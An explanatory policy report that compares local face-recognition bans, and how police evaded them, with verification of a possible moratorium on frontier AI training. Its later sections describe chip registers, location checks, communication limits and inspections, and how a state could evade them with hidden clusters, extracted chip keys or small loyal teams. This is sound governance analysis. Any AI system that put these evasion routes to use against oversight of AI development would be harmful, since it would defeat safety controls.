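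Neither city bill would bind the New York Police Department, which ran more than 22,000 face recognition searches between 2016 and 2019 by Ban the Scan's count. Of the state bills in the table, only the first would bind the department. If the council passed its two bills and the state legislature passed nothing, the city would restrict private users and leave the police free to continue, roughly the reverse of San Francisco's rule. The city would also struggle to list which of its agencies use the technology. At the March hearing, an official from its technology office said the office had no full inventory of the biometric data that city agencies collect.

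Legislators can also exempt whole industries from a ban. Syracuse's council voted in May 2026 to ban biometric surveillance in most businesses but exempted financial institutions.

### Companies that sell face recognition

A government could reduce the number of parties that must comply by applying a moratorium to suppliers, as Bachelet proposed in 2021 when she included sale in hers. Clearview AI, an American company that matches faces against pictures collected from the internet, had 3,100 law enforcement clients in the United States in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images*. A single order to Clearview to stop selling would have affected far more agencies than all the local bans combined.

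State legislators have mostly not used this route against Clearview. Biometric Update's *Regulatory dust settles around Clearview leaving one big facial recognition market* reports that most of the recent state laws don't cover the company because it deals only with law enforcement. Other suppliers could also take over its customers, since they would not need scarce hardware.

### Companies that can train frontier models

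The list for a development moratorium depends on how close to the frontier a company has to be. A broad version has about 14 names:

- In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, train large general-purpose models. Amazon and Microsoft also train their own, besides renting computers to others.
- In China, the main developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, ByteDance, Tencent and Zhipu.
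- In Europe, Mistral in Paris is the only company with a comparable programme.

A moratorium on developing AI that covered only companies whose models compete for first place would apply to perhaps three to five companies, all American. Such a narrow scope would be unwise, because a company just behind the leaders could soon take their place once they stopped.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The executives agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee.

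In December the six companies agreed on dates. Each is to form its internal safety team, hire the auditor and publish a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

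None of this suspends any training. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties, and Trump called them morally binding. They show which companies a government can and cannot get to sign a common text so far. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed on the accord, but neither company signed, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

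A second US government list covers companies that signed agreements on the Pentagon's use of their models. They are SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the start-up Reflection, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Anthropic and Meta are only on the first list. Together, the two lists name nine companies, all American.

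If the five developers that signed the accord stopped training, the other nine on the broad list could continue, including all six in China. The US government is not trying to include the Chinese companies. The president rejected cooperation with China on AI safety while announcing the accord (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

### Chipmakers and cloud providers

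Governments could reach developers through the few companies that supply their hardware. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, although Google, Amazon and AMD also design some. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of these chips. To print their finest patterns, it needs machines that only ASML in the Netherlands knows how to build. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) lists this concentration as one reason why computing is easier to govern than data or algorithms.

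Cloud providers could also help enforce a moratorium on development. Many developers rent some or all of their computers from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which could refuse to host a training run above a stated limit. But Google and Meta own their data centres, so to cover their training runs, the rule would have to apply to in-house use as well as rentals.

Both routes have limits. Suppliers can withhold new chips, but chips already installed will keep working for years. China also has a partly separate supply chain. Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them, though in smaller numbers and with less advanced equipment. Nvidia signed the accord, but the accord's four kinds of control don't cover who may buy Nvidia's chips.

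### Why the list grows

The list of 14 would change during a long moratorium. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million in computing today. If the compute needed halves every eight months, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the same ability would cost $12.5 million after two years and about $1.6 million after four, even if chips got no cheaper. With a halving time of 14 months, it would cost about $9 million after four years. A few dozen companies might be able to afford a $100 million training run, while many thousands of companies and universities could afford one at $1.6 million.

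A developer needs skilled staff and good training data as well as money, and Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest that costs may fall more slowly for small training runs. But costs are still falling, so a moratorium lasting several years has to bind parties that nobody could have named when it began.

The number of parties a development moratorium must bind grows faster when developers release model weights openly, as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral have. Anyone who starts from published weights can skip the most expensive stage and pay only for further training, which may take a small fraction of the original compute. If a developer publishes a model just below the forbidden level, anyone who can afford the remaining training can cross that level. Drafters could limit this by counting the original compute towards the total for any later training, but they would then have to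 bind an unknown number of people who hold copies.

Face recognition has already spread this way, but city bans still partly work because each city needs to control only its own users.

### Ninety cities and nine developers

Suppose police in 100 cities of equal size use live face recognition, and 90 of the cities suspend it. Residents of those 90 cities no longer face scanning by their own police, so the moratorium protects 90% of the people. If one more city refuses, the figure falls to 89%. If the cities differ in size and the ten that refuse hold 40% of the population, the other 90 protect only 60%. In both cases, each city that suspends face recognition protects its own residents, whatever the other cities do.

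Now suppose ten developers could each build a system that endangers everyone, and nine of them stop. If the tenth builds the system, people who live near the other nine are in as much danger as anyone else. Compliance is again 90%, but in this case it protects nobody fully.

How much protection is left depends on how likely each developer is to cause the disaster. Call that probability p, and assume that the developers' chances are independent. If k developers continue, the probability of at least one disaster is:

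P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Risk from each developer (p) | All ten continue | One continues |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 5% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 90% |

If nine developers comply and one refuses, the halt removes most of the danger when each developer poses a 5% risk, but hardly any when each poses a 90% risk. People who think advanced AI is very likely to be catastrophic therefore have the strongest reason to insist that everybody stop, while those who expect occasional accidents can see a good deal of value in a partial halt.

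The assumption of independence probably makes a partial halt look more effective than it is. If the danger comes from a flaw in the methods that all developers share, ten attempts are not much riskier than one, because the first successful developer would run into the same flaw. But a single developer without competitors might take more care, which would lower its p.

### Where the contrast weakens

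A partial halt can delay the danger even when it cannot prevent it. Suppose the leading developer would reach the dangerous level in two years and the slowest of the ten in three. If only the slowest continues, everybody gains a year to improve safeguards or persuade it to join, but if the leader continues, they gain no time. How much time a refusal takes away therefore depends mostly on who refuses. The year could shrink if the remaining developer hired the others' staff or bought their chips, as a competitor would be tempted to do. Suppliers could lengthen it by refusing to sell to that developer, which is the best argument for binding Nvidia and TSMC as well as the laboratories.

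However, a city protects its residents less completely than the example suggests. Clearview's database has more than 70 billion images, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*, and a San Franciscan's picture can be among them whatever the city's police do. Biometric Update's article on the company's legal position reports that Australian police supplied material to an international database that American officers then searched with Clearview's software, so one country's rules may not prevent police in another from using the software on material it has shared.

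Syracuse had a similar experience with number-plate readers. According to the American Immigration Council and IRIS's *Syracuse, NY Common Council Revokes Flock Safety License Plate Reader Contract*, the city's police had inadvertently joined a national network run by the supplier, Flock Safety. This opened local drivers' data to millions of outside searches, thousands of which concerned immigration. The readers recorded cars rather than faces, but a shared network could spread images of faces in the same way.

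Suppose 30% of the harm to a city's residents comes from outside searches that its moratorium cannot affect. The 90 complying cities would then remove 63% of the total harm (0.9 × 0.7) instead of 90%. That is a real loss, but refusals elsewhere do not undo the reduction in the complying cities.

Some harms from developing AI are local too. A town that blocks a data centre spares its residents the noise and the demand for water, even if the company builds in the next county. In this respect, the town is in almost the same position as a city that switches off its cameras. But blocking the data centre does not by itself protect residents from a dangerous model that the company trains in the next county.

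## How breaches of use moratoria come to light

A city that suspends face recognition protects its residents only if its officers comply. Breaches can stay hidden even though the cameras hang over public streets and the arrests often happen there too. Police in San Francisco, Austin and New Orleans got around local limits on the technology, and in each city the public took about two years or longer to find out. Those limits were permanent, but officers could have broken temporary ones in the same ways.

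### San Francisco

Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, city departments may not obtain, keep, access or use face recognition on city-issued software or devices, or any information that comes from it. A department may receive results it didn't ask for, provided it logs them in its annual surveillance report.

San Francisco's ban took effect in July 2019. On 20 May 2020, an officer investigating a robbery sent pictures of the suspect to a fusion centre, an office where law enforcement agencies pool information, and asked for a face search. Eight days later the same officer sent pictures from another robbery and from an assault on an elderly man. In June 2021 a second officer, looking for a stabbing suspect, made the same request to a fusion centre and then to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. A San Francisco officer eventually recognised the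 stabbing suspect from an ordinary police alert.

These details come from a two-page letter that the San Francisco Police Department (2023) sent to the city's Board of Supervisors in February 2023 to supplement its annual surveillance reports. The department counted four requests, while MacMillan (2024), a Washington Post reporter, counted five searches, apparently because one request concerned two crimes. By July 2024 the police had admitted to six breaches and blamed most of them on two officers, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*.

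The department did not train its staff on the law until September 2020, four months after the first officer's requests. The second officer had less excuse for not knowing the law, because the department had sent all its members a bulletin in January 2021 saying that they could not lawfully obtain face recognition results from outside agencies either.

Secure Justice, a nonprofit that monitors police surveillance, says it received documents about the outside searches in 2021, at least a year before the supervisors got their letter. It asked the city to correct the breaches and sued in 2024, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025). The group relies on officers' emails and alleges that the police left several breaches out of their annual reports, according to KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans*. It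 wants a court order and an audit covering five years. Two months before the suit, a police spokesman told MacMillan that any claim of routine use beyond the published cases was false.

### Austin

Austin City Council's *Resolution No. 20200611-095* (2020) barred the city from using face recognition for policing or surveillance, and from using "information obtained" from it. If the city received such information inadvertently, or if police thought they needed it because of an imminent threat, the city manager had to approve it and the city had to report it promptly to the council and the public.

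Leander, a suburb about 30 miles to the north, had no such rule, and its police subscribed to Clearview AI. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed the Leander police at least six times to ask for face searches. Leander officers also sent results in at least seven more cases in which MacMillan found no clear request. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin officers passed his name to one another. A detective who wrote to him in December 2022 said the robbery unit had recommended him.

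Some of these searches seem to have worked. An Austin officer replied "That's him!" to one set of pictures, and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault. Another search pointed to a 20-year-old as a suspect in an armed robbery. He says he is innocent, while prosecutors cite a matching hand tattoo and clothing.

MacMillan learned of the 13 cases from public-records requests and documents from confidential sources. According to Biometric Update, the police department opened a review and said nobody had authorised the searches, and the city said it had not known about the matter. If that is right, the duty to report exceptions had no effect on these officers, since an officer who had not asked the city manager for permission was unlikely to report the search to the council.

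Austin has since begun to widen its oversight. In early 2026 its council passed the TRUST Act, a resolution that requires departments to write policies for their surveillance technology, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act to create framework*. The City of Austin (2026) listed face recognition among the technologies covered.

### New Orleans

New Orleans had already replaced its ban on face recognition with limits when its police made their most far-reaching use of it. Under a 2022 ordinance, they could use the technology only to look for specific suspects in violent crimes. An officer had to send a still picture to a state fusion centre in Baton Rouge, where examiners returned a match only if at least two agreed. The police had to report these searches to the city council, and they could not use face recognition as a "surveillance tool" to track people in public.

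The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed that from early 2023 many officers received facial recognition alerts from Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde. Project NOLA has access to about 5,000 cameras in the city, many of them on bars and shops, and Lagarde added more than 200 that could recognise faces. Software compared each passing face with a watch list Lagarde had compiled himself. When it found a likely match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones, and the officers went to make an arrest. Project NOLA had no contract with the city. Officers downloaded the app and signed up individually, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial*.

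The Post linked the network to dozens of arrests. At least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges, so the ordinance would not have allowed even a still-picture search for them. Project NOLA claimed a part in at least 34 arrests, but nobody can check that number because the city does not track these cases and the nonprofit publishes only some of them. Lawful searches through Baton Rouge had helped with one arrest since October 2022. Investigators had complained that these searches were slow and often found nothing, which may explain why the app was popular.

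The Post's reporters began requesting records about the alerts in February 2025. In early April the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts after a captain identified them as a possible problem during a review. Kirkpatrick has presented the pause as the department's own decision, but it came about two months after the reporters' first requests, so it is hard to know whether the police would have acted without them.

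The pause was also narrow, stopping only the automatic alerts to city officers' phones. Lagarde's staff still passed on locations by telephone, text and email, and the alerts still went to state police and federal agencies. When ten prisoners escaped from the city's jail in May, Kirkpatrick said her department had used the technology that day to identify one of them.

Emails show that officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects in November 2025, seven months into the pause. In one, Lagarde told a detective that he had reactivated her account. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, obtained the emails through records requests, according to *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026). He has received no records from after November 2025. The known use therefore lasted almost three years, and the emails contain no sign that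 it stopped then.

After the Post's story, a council member proposed to legalise the arrangement. *Project Dystopia*, Agaro's (2025) analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, reports that Ordinance 35,137 would have authorised continued use of Project NOLA's live system. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* reports that the proposal included new rules and reporting duties but did not advance. A plan for a city-run system also stalled, partly because of fears that state or federal agencies would take it over. The council left the 2022 limits in place. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes this outcome as a refusal by the council, while Michigan Public describes it as a postponed decision.

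### What people in the street could see

Some of the New Orleans cameras flash red and blue lights, and Lagarde announced some of his successful matches on Facebook. Yet in December 2025, seven months after the Post's story, most people on Bourbon Street still seemed unaware that many of the cameras above them could identify faces, as Michigan Public reported. Most of the network's cameras only record, and a passer-by is unlikely to be able to tell them from the 200 or so that can also identify faces. An operator can also change what the software does with the pictures without touching the camera.

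There was even less to see in San Francisco and Austin, because the officers used no special cameras. They emailed pictures to somebody in another office, who ran the search.

An arrest does not reveal how the police found the person. The Washington Post reconstructed a 2024 case in which a New Orleans detective asked Lagarde to help find a man who had snatched a mobile phone. Lagarde's software searched old footage for the man's clothing, which produced better pictures of his face, and a face search then suggested a name. The detective compared the suspect's appearance and tattoos with photographs on social media and got a warrant. Lagarde put the man on the watch list, and a few days later the cameras spotted him in the French Quarter. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help in identifying him, but not the face recognition or the alert.

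Omissions like this are common even where the technology is legal. Miami police who had identified protesters by face recognition wrote only that they had used "investigative means", according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*. The legal reasoning is that a match is a lead, not evidence. The software suggests a name, a detective looks for other proof, and the prosecutor presents only that proof in court. MacMillan, who interviewed lawyers and judges, found that prosecutors in most places therefore do not have to tell defendants about the search. A defence lawyer who does not know about a search cannot challenge it or discover that it broke a local rule.

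People whom the police arrest by mistake have the strongest reason to investigate. MacMillan counted seven wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by May 2024, and by mid-2026 the number had passed a dozen, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Lawsuits over these arrests have exposed how police use the software, but none of the three breaches came to light this way. A search leads to a mistaken arrest only when the software is wrong and the police act on the error. All the searches that San Francisco's police described in their 2023 letter found nobody, so no defendant could complain about them.

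### When another agency runs the search

Some cities' bans let police get face recognition results from others, so there may be no breach to detect. In early 2021 The Markup examined 17 bans and found that officials in six of the cities acknowledged that police could do this. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts technology that "another government entity" operates, and Boston, Madison and Alameda have similar wording. A Pittsburgh officer who asks a state agency for a search can argue that this breaks no rule, even though the effect on the person in the picture is the same. Ricky Burgess, a councilman who voted for Pittsburgh's ordinance under protest, called it window dressing.

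People disagree about what these laws allow. In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief said her department could use face recognition results from outside agencies and businesses. An ACLU lawyer who read the same ordinance said it had no exceptions and that officers could not spend any working time on face recognition.

San Francisco and Austin tried to close this gap, which is why the requests there count as breaches. Read literally, the phrase "on City-issued software" in San Francisco's ordinance could exclude a search that another agency runs on its own computers. The police have not relied on that reading, and their spokesman accepted that the requests violated the ordinance.

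The exception for unsolicited results is a bigger problem. In 2020 San Francisco police sent other agencies a bulletin with a picture of a man suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a fusion centre outside the city's control, ran a face search and sent back a name. The police said they had not asked for the search and had already recognised the man. The centre's director said it runs a search whenever it receives an identification request.

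Chesa Boudin, then the district attorney, later told MacMillan that police commonly sent out such bulletins knowing that others might run the search for them. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Emails alone might not settle the dispute, because the same bulletin can be both a genuine appeal for witnesses and a hint to anyone with the software to run a search. Under Austin's rule, the police's intent would not matter, at least on paper, because the rule covers the information regardless of who asked for it.

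In New Orleans the outside party was a private group, and officials argued that its alerts were just tips. Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared Lagarde to a resident who looks out of her window and reports a crime. The Washington Post weakens that comparison, because it found many cases in which officers approached Lagarde for footage or help finding a suspect. Stanley reports that Wollenweber filed complaints against officers who had sent photographs, and that the department dismissed the complaints because it did not consider such requests a "use" of face recognition. Under that reading, an officer could not break the ordinance as long as somebody else operated the software.

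### How long discovery took

| City | First known breach | Public disclosure | Delay | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | May 2020 | February 2023 | 33 months | Police report to the supervisors |
| Austin | May 2022 | May 2024 | 24 months | Records requests and confidential sources |
| New Orleans | Early 2023 | May 2025 | About 27 months | Police records, court files and Facebook posts |

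These delays matter more for a moratorium than for a ban. If each city had suspended face recognition for one year from the date of the first known breach, the suspension would have ended before the public heard of any violation. Officials deciding whether to extend it would have seen no violations on record.

Most known breaches came to light through records requests, which succeed only when a written record exists and the requester knows what to ask for. Reporters for The Lens spent a year obtaining thousands of documents to map surveillance in New Orleans for *Neighborhoods Watched* (2021), but the Project NOLA alerts began only after that. Phone calls leave much less for reporters to request than emails do. The New Orleans police reportedly keep no records of the alerts they receive (ACLU, 2025). Project NOLA deletes its video after 30 days and, as a private body, is largely exempt from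 public-records law.

The mandatory reports were a poor source of information about breaches. The New Orleans police's reports to the council included none of the Project NOLA cases. San Francisco's police disclosed breaches in a report, but only after internal investigators and a city oversight agency had examined the requests and Secure Justice had obtained its documents. The department's list of annual surveillance reports runs to 2024 and includes only that one document on face recognition. Officers may have stopped asking for searches, or the department may not know about later ones.

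The known cases are therefore a minimum. Austin's 13 searches all went through one neighbouring police force. If investigators found only one search in four, the true number would be about 50, but nobody knows the proportion because unrecorded searches cannot be counted. A lack of reported breaches in a smaller city is also weak evidence of compliance, since it may only mean that nobody has asked for police emails.

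### Rules that leave evidence

Whether an email could prove a breach depended largely on the ban's wording. In San Francisco and Austin, a message asking another force for a face search was close to proof, since the rules covered information obtained from the software as well as the software itself. In New Orleans, similar messages led to an argument about what counted as "use". A drafter can avoid that argument by forbidding officers to request, receive or act on a result, whoever runs the search.

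San Francisco's duty to log unsolicited results is also useful, because failing to log one is itself a breach. But it relies on the department to report its own mistakes. An auditor could do better by asking the agencies that run searches, such as fusion centres and neighbouring forces, for a list of requests from the city's officers and comparing it with the city's reports. However, in *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), the San Francisco Controller's Office found that the city had assigned no body to monitor compliance with the surveillance law. It also found that 31 technologies already in use when the law passed in 2019, 22 of them belonging to the police, still had no approved policy.

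Outsiders filled some of that gap because the law lets people sue if the city fails to correct a violation within 30 days of being told about it. EFF argues that officials rarely have the resources to police their colleagues and may not want to expose them. Residents, however, need lawyers, whose fees the city must pay if the residents win. A bill that Supervisor Matt Dorsey introduced in September 2025 would make such suits much more expensive to bring. According to San Francisco Public Press' *Provision in megabill could lead to more surveillance in SF*, that bill was still pending when supervisors took up a second proposal in 2026. The second proposal would have the controller audit compliance every five years instead of every year. Lee Hepner, who helped write the original law, warned that in five years departments could lawfully erase the data and the deadlines for legal action could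 pass. Departments already report only every two years after their first report.

Private operators are harder to check, but a city can have some leverage over them. Lagarde says he requires a case number for every face recognition request from law enforcement, so Project NOLA may hold a better record of police use than the police do. Stanley says the police department lets the group put cameras on city property. New Orleans could make that permission conditional on the group giving its request log to an auditor.

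## How a breach of a training halt could be detected

A developer that breaks a training halt needs thousands of chips, a building for them and a large supply of electricity. These are much harder to hide than a breach of a ban on face recognition, which a police officer can commit with one email. But many of the experiments that lead to better training methods need only a few chips, and a halt that didn't cover them might not work for long.

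No governments have yet agreed to halt training, so nobody has tested any detection method against a state hiding a training run. The evidence consists of arithmetic, experience from arms control and researchers' judgements about equipment that mostly does not exist yet.

### Chips and power

Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the limit in the Sanders-Casar bill. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get 40% of that, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Ninety days last about 7.8 million seconds, so the run needs:

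10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

At up to 700 watts each, about 32,000 H100s draw up to about 22 megawatts. The rest of the servers, the network and the cooling also need power. If this other equipment doubles the total, the site draws about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes.

The result depends on the number format and the chip. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and developers can use 8-bit numbers for much of a training run. Nvidia's newer B200 peaks at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second and draws about 1,000 watts.

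| Chip and assumptions | Useful operations per second | Chips for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | Power for the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 40% of peak | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| H100, 8-bit, 50% of peak | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 13,000 | 18 MW |
| B200, 16-bit, 40% of peak | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 14,000 | 29 MW |

A violator could also use fewer chips for longer. Spread over a full year, the run in the first row would need about 8,000 H100s and 11 megawatts, which would still take an industrial site, but a much less conspicuous one.

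An experiment of 10²¹ FLOP is too small for a satellite to detect. Eight H100s could finish it in under four days, drawing about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

### A draft agreement with a much lower limit

One detailed plan for policing a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence built with present methods could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. Members would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Companies could keep running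 existing models but could train them further with no more than 10²³ FLOP.

The limit, about a third of the compute DeepSeek used for its V3 model, is deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. But a low limit makes breaches much harder to detect by their physical footprint. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP over 90 days needs only about half a megawatt and 320 H100s, which would fit in part of an ordinary office building.

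Scher and colleagues propose monitoring every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Few individuals own that many, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

### Declaring and counting chips

Detecting a breach starts with owners declaring their chips. Under the draft, each country would submit a register of its chip clusters, listing their locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and network connections, and update it every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

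Inspectors would then compare the register with sales records from chip designers, server builders and distributors, which is feasible because few companies make advanced chips. Random sampling also works well for registered chips. If a country had registered a million chips and secretly moved 32,000 of them, an inspector who asked to see 100 at random would have a 96% chance of picking at least one that was missing.

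Sampling cannot find unregistered chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. Even the lower figure is three times what the 10²⁶ run needs. The problem would be worst just after a halt began and should shrink with time, since AI chips usually last only a few years and factories could register every new one.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also favour following chips over searching for buildings. Covert data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. They describe two ways to keep track of chips:

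- **Visits.** Inspectors count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This could start immediately, but it requires a state to let foreigners into its data centres.
- **Remote location checks.** Servers around the world send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The method needs no visits and reveals only a rough location. But the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Existing chips are probably not secure enough to prevent a capable state from doing so.

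### Finding and entering undeclared sites

How easily authorities can find a hidden cluster depends on its size. The times in the table are the draft's estimates, which assume 8-bit training at half of peak speed. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per H100, as in the calculation above.

| Cluster size in H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
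| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 140 kW | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 22 kW | 2 years | Year 2 |

Under the schedule, authorities would register clusters of each size at about the time those clusters could complete a forbidden training run. The exception is the largest clusters, which intelligence agencies probably already know about. The schedule does not quite match the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100s.

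Satellites help with the top two rows. A site with more than 10,000 H100s usually has a large building and its own electrical substation, and gives off a lot of waste heat. Inspectors could also visit other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has converted them. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether authorities could reliably find clusters of 1,000 chips, and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. For these, investigators would rely on sales records, informants and police work.

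Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have less confidence in satellites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) classes satellite images as only a supplement, because a determined state can disguise a data centre. It adds that a disguise usually requires extra contractors, any of whom might reveal it.

A suspicious site has to be inspected in person. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. However, every inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Read literally, this lets either country block an inspection on its own territory, which the Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow its members to do. Both would keep their own intelligence services, and refusing an inspection would look bad, but the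 refusal would not show the other country what was in the building.

### What declared chips are computing

An inspector inside a declared data centre cannot tell by looking at the racks whether they are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. That requires further methods, most of which are still proposals.

One method is compute accounting. The owner logs every job and the inspector verifies a sample, to show that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run. The lower the compute limit, the more precise the accounting must be. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ useful FLOP in 90 days. If the inspector cannot account for 5% of that, the gap is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is small compared with a limit of 10²⁶ but 16 times the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the inspector would have to account for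 all but about 0.3% of the chips' work.

An inspector can verify a log by rerunning random parts of the work it records. The developer saves copies of the model's weights during training, and the inspector starts from one copy, repeats the training up to the next, and checks whether the results roughly match. This requires computers that both sides trust not to leak the model or falsify the result, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

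They see more promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips. In ordinary training, chips working on one model have to combine their corrections to all of its weights after each step. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes per step. A model that answers questions sends out only a few bytes per word. An inspector could therefore let 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but restrict their connection to the rest of the building. The chips could then serve customers but could hardly take part in a large training run. The equipment would need only minor changes, and the inspector would never see any code. However, researchers are finding ways to train with less communication, which would make this limit less effective, so the draft agreement would restrict research on those methods.

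A more ambitious proposal is to attach a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They found that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, although physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology.

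### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine such methods into six layers, each meant to verify compliance on its own. An inspector has to confirm four things: that owners describe their computing honestly, that the computing they describe is allowed, that known data centres do no other computing, and that no large hidden data centres exist. The inspector needs strong evidence on all four, because a violator needs to get past only one of these checks.

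| Layer | What it could catch | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | False logs and undeclared work; self-locking chips could also make hidden sites useless | Basic versions are on sale but are probably hackable | Few if the features work; models, data and code if they fail |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Work that does not match the owner's log | Unproven; the strongest version needs redesigned network hardware | Models and training data, unless both sides vet the devices |
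| Power meters and other sensors, plus reruns | Large amounts of undeclared work on known chips | Analysis methods are incomplete | Little from the meters; models, data and code during reruns |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that a willing employee knows about | Could start with little preparation | Whatever the employee discloses beyond the breach |
| Interviews with staff | Any breach that staff fail to conceal | Could start with little preparation | Trade secrets, if questions go beyond an agreed list |
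| National intelligence | Any breach, even without the suspect's cooperation | Agencies already do similar work | Whatever an agency can obtain |

The hardware layers are the least ready. Chipmakers sell a feature called confidential computing, which is meant to let two parties run an agreed test on a model without either seeing the other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic. But a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020, and an intelligence service would have far more resources. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

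If each of the six layers had a 30% chance of catching a given breach, and the layers worked independently, together they would catch it 88% of the time. The three that rely on people would catch it 66% of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a state could weaken all three layers that rely on people at once by keeping its project to a small, loyal team.

The scheme is also meant only for large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of advanced chips working for several months. It would cover the 10²⁶ run, but it was not designed to find 320 chips working for 90 days, let alone eight chips working for four days.

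### People who know about a secret run

Training a leading model takes many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft, and Google listed 1,254 for an early version of Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a forbidden project, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. With a team of 20, the chance would be 18%.

Governments can make each person more likely to report a breach. The draft agreement would void any confidentiality contract that prevented a report, and would require members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a precedent for paying whistleblowers. The commission gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.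 But its informants mostly report on companies. An employee of a secret state project would risk much more, and might believe that the project was protecting the country.

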